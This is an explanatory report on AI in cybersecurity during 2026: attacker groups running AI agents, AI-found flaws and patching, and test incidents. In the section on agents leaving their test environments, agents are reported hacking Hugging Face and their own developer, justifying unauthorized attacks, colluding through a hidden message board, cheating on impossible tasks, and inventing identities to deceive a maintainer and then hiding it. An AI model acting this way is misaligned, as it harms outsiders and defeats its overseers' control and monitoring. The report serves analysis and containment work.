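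The complaints were reasonable. The first was the most serious because the problem it described kept outsiders from checking the rest. Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if one group could do this with ordinary software and a commercial model, others soon could too, a prediction that was easier to test than the percentage.

### Five groups in 2026

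Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the intrusion cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. None of these attackers used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model families.

| Group | What the AI did | What people did | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian-speaking spies | Built and repaired tools, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Chose each target and refined the agents' instructions | Email from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
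| GTG-50014, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang | Searched for exposed passwords, explored networks, copied data | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | Over a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking spies, two of them students | Searched for new flaws and wrote exploits around the clock | Built the system and took part in intrusions | Students' personal data and a government agency's records on citizens |
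| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking extortionist | Tested websites and exploited the flaws it found | Set the limits of each attack | 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI vendor's keys |
| GTG-50029, a lone French-speaking activist | Scouted targets, wrote exploits, checked findings | Chose political targets and published stolen data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and 140,000 records that included political opinions |

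Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malicious programs. If a product detected one, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until no product did.

Rebuilding tools quickly with AI agents weakens Hutchins and colleagues' argument that attackers who reuse tools give defenders something to recognise. Suppose a program works for ten days before defenders can detect it. If a programmer then needs ten days to rebuild it, the attackers have a working tool half the time. If agents need half a day, the attackers have one 95 per cent of the time. Anthropic says attackers can outrun detection this way "at least in theory". Defenders who look for malicious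 behaviour have a better chance than those who look for known files, because a rebuilt program still has to contact its operator and copy data out.

The group was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It then spent several days working out how the system was built. Such a kit may not include the trained model, but it could help an enemy look for ways to fool the drone without capturing one first.

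The criminals' cases are the best evidence of how fast AI-run intrusions can be. One affiliate of ShinyHunters collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The operators often didn't understand the networks they were in and left the details to the AI. The operators who broke into an energy company claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic reports this only as their claim, but if it is true, one intrusion gave them access to a fleet of machines.

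Several groups also stole the keys that companies use to run AI models and switched their own attacks to those keys, so the victims paid for the AI. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Stolen keys make an attempt even cheaper than the cost model assumed, and they make the activity look like a legitimate customer's.

GTG-50020 wanted a better model as well as free use of existing ones. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, repeating one method with small changes. It also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

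Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of the most serious cases a person directed every step, and people generally controlled the choice of targets and how to make money. Anthropic chose its most notable cases to report, so activists who used Claude and failed would probably not have appeared. This could partly explain why the activist's success rate was one in three, when the cost model assumes one in a hundred for the agent.

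### Google's six-hour case

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated from the victim's side. A suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built an attack framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The AI planned the campaign, scanned for targets, collected passwords and other login details, and fixed problems without an operator. It switched between internet addresses belonging to the victim, so the traffic looked legitimate.

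The campaign took less than six hours and compromised thousands of login credentials belonging to other organisations. Public accounts do not report how many were later used or how much money the victims lost. The accounts also differ on some details. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits AI agents with the initial break-in, whereas SiliconANGLE describes the attacker as assembling the framework after the break-in. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* attributes the campaign to a gang called TeamPCP, but The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) does not.

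Many organisations could not respond in time to an attack that finishes within six hours. If it starts at 11 p.m. and the only security employee arrives at 8 a.m., the attacker will have been finished for at least three hours.

When Google published this case in September, it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but by 16 November it had. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, which succeeded without help but left conspicuous traces. *Google* (Mancini, 2026) reports that the company now places the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. So "fully automated" seems to describe how an attack is carried out, while a person still decides to start it.

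### Attacks with ordinary models

The strongest evidence against the sceptics came from attacks that did not depend on Anthropic's or Google's models. ARTEX, a free security-testing program released in July 2026, directs a team of AI agents through an intrusion and works with whichever language model the user connects to it. Seven South Korean financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike linked the attacks to ARTEX by recovering ARTEX's settings and session records from the attackers' computers.

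Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, points out that the attackers used mid-range open-weight models to repeat well-known methods on a large scale, and needed neither a frontier model nor a zero-day. On 21 October Microsoft reported that a group aligned with the Chinese state had also used ARTEX, in that case to attack a software supplier.

A larger campaign had begun four days earlier. In *ARTEX at Scale*, Trent (2026) relays CrowdStrike's finding that another China-linked group used ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, or a new target about every 80 minutes on average. A person steered the agents, which shared what they learned, changed route when something blocked them and avoided computers with strong protection. The figure counts organisations attacked, some of which may have kept the agents out.

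These attacks are also cheap. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reports that AI use cost up to $1,500 in some campaigns and that gaining high privileges took under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that modified copies and a paid edition remain in use. One copy contained a backdoor, so some attackers' own systems may be compromised.

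Together, these cases remove much of the doubt about the 2025 report. The evidence that AI can run large parts of an intrusion no longer comes from one developer alone, because CrowdStrike has the attackers' records and Mandiant has investigated a victim's systems. Anthropic now publishes technical traces for several groups. Two months before Anthropic did, Microsoft independently described how GTG-20006 reached hotel guests through the hotels' WiFi. But nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the figure of 80 to 90 per cent. The sceptics were also right that the attackers used ordinary methods, but this turned out to be a poor reason for reassurance, because ordinary methods are the easiest to copy.

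### Mostly old weaknesses

Anthropic found that the attackers in its cases relied on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, made the same point in November, saying that the attacks exploited unfixed problems faster and at greater scale. The NCSC's findings in Britain are consistent with this.

Attackers found new flaws in a few cases. One of GTG-10007's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. The group also confirmed several new flaws in a major security product, using copies in its own laboratory. GTG-50029, the activist, found an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it successfully on at least four sites. These flaws were all new examples of familiar types of mistake, so they are consistent with Anthropic's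 statement that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes criminals developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many organisations at once. It bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computers, although an attacker still needed a valid password. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack. There is no known harm.

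Google inferred the use of AI partly from the style of the code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also argued that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, a kind of flaw that language models are good at finding and older scanning tools tend to miss. This makes it plausible that a model found the flaw but does not prove it.

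Because old weaknesses were so common, installing fixes, replacing exposed passwords and limiting what each account can do would have made many of these attacks harder, whether a person or an AI carried them out. Organisations that lag in security have had this advice for years, but they now have less time to act on it.

### How a developer's threat report is made

A developer usually starts with automated filters that flag suspicious requests. Investigators then read the account's activity, decide what the user was trying to do, and look for connections to known groups. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe this work at Anthropic in unusual detail in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and compared a summary of each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attack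 techniques.

Most of the 832 users still used AI mainly to prepare for attacks, so the dramatic cases were not typical. Of these users, 574 had asked for help developing malware or other tools, while only 54 had used AI to move from computer to computer inside a network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score. The proportion with a medium score or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but it could explain all of it. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse the model in each half-year and 400 of them are higher-risk. In the first half, the company catches 100 of those 400 and 200 of the other 600, so a third of the users it catches are higher-risk. In the second half, better filters for serious misuse let it catch 250 of the 400, while it again catches 200 of the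 others. The proportion rises to 56 per cent, although the amount of misuse has not changed.

Users in the second half asked for more help with work inside networks and less with writing malware, which suggests a real change. But the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a long intrusion leaves more detail than a few questions about code, so the sample may overrepresent long intrusions. The scores measure how worrying an account's activity was, so a rising score doesn't mean more attacks succeeded.

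A developer cannot see attackers who use somebody else's model. This blind spot is growing because a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no account for anyone to ban. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects one China-linked group of running such a model inside its victims' cloud systems. The attackers that Anthropic and Google can still see may therefore be the careless ones, or those who need a stronger model badly enough to risk exposure.

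Developers can also see what attackers tried more clearly than what they achieved. An operator may falsely claim to the model that he has access to a system, and the model may produce a false report of success. Incident responders such as Mandiant can examine the damage but often cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent entered the commands.

The companies that publish these reports can also benefit from them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) recommends the company's own AI defence product. Anthropic sells its models to defenders and argues for stricter rules on AI, and a frightening case helps with both. But a developer also embarrasses itself by admitting that its model stole identity records. These interests are more reason to distrust the headlines than the details, particularly when another company has found the same thing.

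### Has the total risen?

These cases cannot establish whether AI has increased the total number of attacks, because the same attacks might have happened without it. For example, a criminal who used to break into ten companies by hand may now break into the same ten with an AI agent.

Governments and victims have provided some evidence of intrusions run by AI, including the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks reported by the UK's NCSC and the breaches in South Korea. LeMagIT's *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend* (2026) describes a wave of agent-run attacks that began in Asia in September and is still spreading. All of this evidence concerns attacks that used AI, and neither the NCSC statement nor the Korean cases show what happened to attacks without AI.

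Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, so it is a useful check on what developers report. It confirms that attackers were adopting AI for tailored deception and for malware that queries a model while it runs. But the investigations took place in 2025, before most of the agent-run campaigns, and Mandiant's clients are organisations that noticed an attack and could pay for help.

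Even a large increase in agent-run attacks could be hard to see in the totals at first. If 100 of 10,000 attacks a year involve agents and that number grows tenfold while the others stay the same, the total rises by only 9 per cent. Ordinary year-to-year changes can be bigger. Losses that Americans reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose by a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, before anyone had documented a campaign like GTG-1002. Most of those losses came from fraud that didn't require breaking into a network, so even a sharp rise in the total would not be clear evidence that intrusions had increased.

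Insurers can measure cost more reliably because they pay for some of the damage. But claims can take months to settle, and insurers often require basic protections before covering a customer. Their figures are therefore likely to miss many of the small, badly defended organisations where Murphy and Stone expect most of the increase. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that AI-run intrusions have increased. It is plausible that AI has also raised the total number or cost of attacks, but this has not been measured.

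## Incident reports of AI models that left their test environments

A person intended each of the intrusions that Anthropic, Google and CrowdStrike described. In July 2026, however, AI models attacked companies and tried to deceive strangers during tests, although nobody had told them to. These cases are failures of containment, the practice of keeping a model under test inside the computers it is supposed to use.

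Testers normally put the model in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with little or no internet access. For hacking tests, they also switch off the filters that block harmful requests, because they can learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. Outsiders then depend on the sandbox and whoever is monitoring it for protection.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the infrastructure that runs the company's live service. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own.

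OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working exploits. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. The models ran with the filters off. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that fetched it for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, used it to reach the internet and left messages there for one another. They then looked for the test answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have.

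Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. The agents also attacked OpenAI, their owner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

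OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet during training. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In early July the agents overloaded the software service, so engineers took it offline for repairs, but the people leading that response did not understand the message board's significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by the next day.

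According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the attack three days later, after an alert about its internal network.

OpenAI then shut down the research model, locked away its weights and removed the software service from the test environment. When a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in trial-and-error training, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If staff had treated the June alarm that way, they would have stopped the run two weeks before the break-in.

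### One testing company, two developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems, and it later raised the count to four. All four happened in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

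Meta's case became public a week later. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached an unnamed company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service during a test of the model's hacking ability. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the firm that ran the test. Some of the best public results on Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra also come from Irregular.

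The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes a reply from Irregular, the testing company, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it involved no sandbox escape. The correction is fair because a model connected to the internet by mistake has not broken out of anything. The error also shows that a testing company's mistake can affect several of the developers that use it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

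The programmer Simon Willison (2026) summarises three cases involving Google's model. The model guessed passwords in one and used exposed credentials in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time once it had determined that the systems belonged to a real company.

### The AI Security Institute's test

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs.

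In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says several cases came close to causing harm and that alert people did more to prevent it than any technical barrier.

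Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5 (21 per cent), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). The runs were not independent, which weakens the comparison between the models. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the alert came from general monitoring, and nobody had been watching the test itself during the previous three days. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way and building live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that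 AISI has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

### Did the models go rogue?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks the word "rogue" fits the OpenAI case if it means behaviour far outside what the company intended. He said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. Alan Woodward said in the same article that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", by cheating.

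Several facts support Hobbhahn's view. One OpenAI agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then argued that the goal justified it. Another stopped over the same worry but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". AISI's case is the strongest evidence because poor isolation cannot fully explain it. Open internet access allowed the agent to reach a maintainer, but it doesn't explain why the agent lied to them. In some runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

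It is less clear whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person. AISI reported that the evidence so far was mixed, and it could not yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. An agent that mistook the maintainer for a fictional character would be less worrying than one that knowingly lied to a real person, though the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way.

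In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, Woodward and Rogoyski object to Anthropic's wording that implies the models have intentions, such as "motivated reasoning" and a model "willing" to do harm. They instead stress Anthropic's admission that more than a tenth of its training environments were flawed, and conclude that "humans built the incentives". They also cite the independent evaluator METR, which found that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks in OpenAI's test were impossible to complete without unsanctioned methods.

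OpenAI's figures support them. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 supplied 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. (METR's share is higher than the 22 per cent that no model had solved, perhaps because models had earlier received credit for some impossible tasks by cheating.)

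Other critics focus more on the missing protections. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the real story was "the company failing to contain its own capability test". Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* compares the model to a dog that fetches a ball from the park down the road because that ball is the easiest to find. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product can make a model over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. That fits AISI's statement that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

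Protections that reduce attacks a hundredfold still leave some. Suppose a model attacks an outsider in one of every hundred runs without protections, and in one of every ten thousand with them. A developer that makes a million runs would then have a hundred attacks instead of ten thousand.

People's decisions explain well how the models reached outsiders and why the attacks went on for days, but they explain less well why some agents lied or stole when others in much the same situation refused. One OpenAI agent, for example, called the hacking "clearly unethical" and left the group. Training may reconcile much of the difference between explanations based on people's decisions and those based on the models' own tendencies. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training had rewarded it. In that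 case, people had unintentionally trained the tendency into the model.

In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, thinks that neither "rogue" nor "autonomous" quite describes these agents. He would rather settle who is responsible, and argues that an agent's owner should answer for what it does, as a commander answers for soldiers or robots. This rule works whichever side is right about the machines. Western governments similarly blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, although neither country seems to have intended most of the damage.

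### What better containment would have required

Martin complains that nobody was fully monitoring the agents in real time during the OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI tests. AISI ran its test the week after OpenAI's disclosure, so it had a warning.

The testers had a good reason to switch off the filters, which would have hidden the ability they wanted to measure. But they could still have monitored the test live, because a model hacks just as well when someone is watching. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved them using knowledge of this attack.

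Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, said that OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the rest of the world. Testers can copy the necessary tools in beforehand, but closing the network completely makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up. For most tests, that loss of realism seems acceptable. Testers could keep open access for the few tests that need it, with someone ready to stop those tests.

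### Attacks without an attacker

In the cost model of cyber-attacks, someone attacks when the prize is worth more than the attempt. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for days without such a prize. Most already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they had read about the test online and concluded that the answer alone would not count. That rule did not apply in OpenAI's version of the test, and the attacks gained them no points.

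An accidental attack can hit a target that criminals would ignore and states would be afraid to attack, because fear of retaliation doesn't restrain an owner who doesn't know an attack is under way. Accidental attacks are also hard to trace. For a week after the break-in, neither the victim nor the owner knew whose agents were responsible, even though the two companies were on good terms. Martin cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who asked what international crisis would have followed if the model had been Chinese. The owner's government might sincerely deny involvement, but few would believe it.

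Martin also calls the harm so far negligible, and he is right. He notes that in the same weeks a suspected Iranian intrusion unrelated to AI threatened the water supply in Minnesota. Such incidents are also rare across all testing. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and it found only the four known cases. But AISI had ten bad runs in 122 when it combined a hard task with an open network and no filters. Developers and testers deliberately choose two of those three conditions when they assess how dangerous a new model is.

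### Tests that release rules do not reach

A rule that takes effect when a developer releases a model would not have covered OpenAI's research model, which was never going to be released. Such a rule can add to the danger if it requires tests like these without specifying how to contain them. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch argues for safeguards and reporting duties on the internal use of unreleased models.

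American lawmakers have so far proposed something narrower. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that developers would have to report only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which would exempt that attack. The bill's draft dates from 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack.

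When developers have no duty to report incidents, they decide what the public hears about them. Google knew about its three cases in July and disclosed them in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The company had judged that they did not warrant an announcement because its model had stopped each time and done no harm.

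## What AI has done for defenders

Developers also use AI models to look for flaws in software so that its makers can fix them before anyone attacks. To remove a flaw, defenders have to find it, write and test a fix, and install the fix on every affected machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster and has begun to help with writing and testing fixes, but installing them still depends on the machines' owners.

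### Finding flaws and writing fixes

The best controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that DARPA finished in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven finalist teams entered AI systems that had to find and fix them without human help. The organisers knew where the flaws were, so they could count the ones every team missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and fixed 43. A fix took 45 minutes on average.

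DARPA has also published higher rates, with 86 per cent of flaws found and 68 per cent fixed. These appear to come from dividing the same 54 and 43 flaws by 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The rates in the semifinal a year earlier were 37 and 25 per cent, so the systems improved a lot whichever final rates are used.

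All these figures combine the seven teams' results, and a single system may have done much worse. DARPA advertises an average cost of $152 per successful task, but this counts each team's successes separately, even when several teams worked on the same flaw. Computing cost $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws fixed, which is still within the range that companies pay outsiders for reporting a serious flaw.

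The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced fixes for 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs, or fewer if some fixes overlap, and for none of the six in C programs. The C result is discouraging for vehicles and industrial controllers, because much of their software is written in C. DARPA then paid the finalists to search other important software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

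Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, may have prevented an attack. In July 2025 it found a critical flaw in SQLite, a small database program used in many phones and browsers. Woodward and Rogoyski report Google's account that only attackers had known about the flaw and that a fix came out before they could use it. To know this, Google must have had some intelligence about the attackers, which most software makers lack.

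Models now find flaws faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, and on 2 November 2026 it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
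| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they checked, so most of the findings are probably real. But the people who maintain the open-source programs had fixed only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. The final rate should be higher, because many reports were recent and 3,225 had gone out without an independent check. The number of fixes had risen since spring, when The Next Web counted 97, but more than 4,000 reported flaws still had no known fix in November.

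AI also gives software maintainers more security reports to check. CyberScoop describes a wave of poor AI-generated reports. Between July and October 2026, the small team that handles security for the programming language PHP worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or could not be reproduced. The team published 15 real flaws in the same period.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

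Developers can show that a program is free of certain kinds of flaw with a machine-checkable proof, a mathematical argument that a computer can verify. Defenders would then have fewer fixes to install. Such proofs have required a great deal of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. AI could greatly reduce this work by writing most of each proof.

Such a proof guarantees that a stated property, such as a program never crashing with a memory error, holds for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs somebody tested. The guarantee holds only if the hardware and surrounding software behave as the proof assumes. It does not cover properties that nobody stated, so a program with no memory errors may still accept a factory-set password.

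AI is well suited to writing proofs about software because its mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, so a model can keep trying until it succeeds. The checker doesn't test whether the property was worth proving, so a person still has to decide that. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that proofs could end the race to patch flaws, but Galois sells this kind of verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* is more cautious and recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines. It also asks for concrete plans to get people to adopt the verified code, because those still running the old code aren't protected.

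### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP runs about 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer had noticed signs of one of them in 2024. Nobody knew then how to exploit it, every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on one.

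AI-assisted audits ended the delay. The security firm Calif started examining PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a way to exploit the flaw on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault the same day. Calif was working within an OpenAI programme, so the two searches may have been similar, but the coincidence still suggests that people with similar tools, who could include attackers, will find similar flaws.

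The maintainers spent the next ten weeks on fixes. They planned to give them to the largest hosting companies before telling the public, but the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online on 20 October, two days before the planned release. The foundation published the fixes the next day.

Calif took 12 days to find a way to exploit the flaw, and the maintainers took 71 to fix it. Nobody can tell when the fix will have been installed everywhere, because there is no list of all the servers that run PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Many servers also ran outdated versions.

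*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of their websites offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

The attacks were much less damaging than many people had feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after the release. But on about 26 October the security writer Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of real breaches, although he knew of successful attacks on decoy servers. He thought that none of the publicly available exploits worked. The 4 November headline claim in Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that an exploit "ravages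 servers" is hard to reconcile with these accounts.

It is hard to say how much credit the defenders deserve. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the early, private delivery of fixes to big hosting companies, but also calls the outcome lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. If they had been easy to exploit, the many servers still unpatched at the end of October would have been in serious trouble.

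Somebody disclosed another serious flaw on 23 October, and PHP was still preparing the fix on 19 November, as Arghire reports in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Four days later came news of phpAfterShell, which Arghire (2026) describes as reviving PHP2Shell's attack path. Owners who had rushed to update in October had to update again.

### The November outages

Hurried updates can cause failures of their own. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years.

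Many people suspected an attack or AI. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the Trump administration saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failed server upgrade and said that it did not stem from AI. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate event.)

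The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Officials did not say this of the other four outages, so there is only one confirmed case of urgent patching causing an outage, and five outages in a week could be a coincidence. Still, the NSA has more security expertise than almost any other organisation, so if hurried patching can break its systems, it can probably break a water company's too.

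Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more alarming because they were not attacks. This slightly overstates the danger, since an owner can usually reverse a bad update, while an attacker will try to prevent recovery. But owners now have to choose between installing a fix the same day, which may stop the system, and testing it for a month, which leaves the system open to attack in the meantime.

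### Machines that stay in service for decades

That choice is hardest for industrial equipment, vehicles and weapons. A factory may stop its machines for maintenance only once a year. If a regulator or an armed force has certified one version of the software as safe, the maker may have to test and certify it again after every change.

Suppose that writing a fix takes 30 days and AI cuts this to one. A website that needs five days to test the fix and ten to install it is patched after 16 days instead of 45, which is 64 per cent sooner. The same 29-day saving makes only a 10 per cent difference for a machine that needs 90 days of testing and certification and then a 180-day wait for its next planned stop. That machine is patched after 271 days instead of 300.

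Faster discovery could even leave such a machine worse off for a while. The average number of publicly known flaws that it has at any time is:

*known unfixed flaws = flaws published per year × years until the fix is installed*

If researchers publish four flaws a year in the machine's software and each takes nine months to patch, the machine has an average of three known, unpatched flaws at any time. If AI raises the number published to 40 a year, the average rises to 30. The flaws exist before anyone publishes them, and an attacker with a good model might have found them anyway, but publication helps attackers who could not have found them on their own. Researchers can limit the harm by giving makers more time to fix flaws before publishing them, though the PHP leak shows that the flaws may not stay secret that long.

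Many of these machines contain PHP. Sanabria notes that twelve-year-old home routers and many office appliances use it for their control pages. He considers them low-risk as long as untrusted networks cannot reach them, and advises owners to fix public websites first. Isolation is often the only quick way to protect old equipment, but it has to be maintained for years, and a weapon with a radio is never completely isolated.

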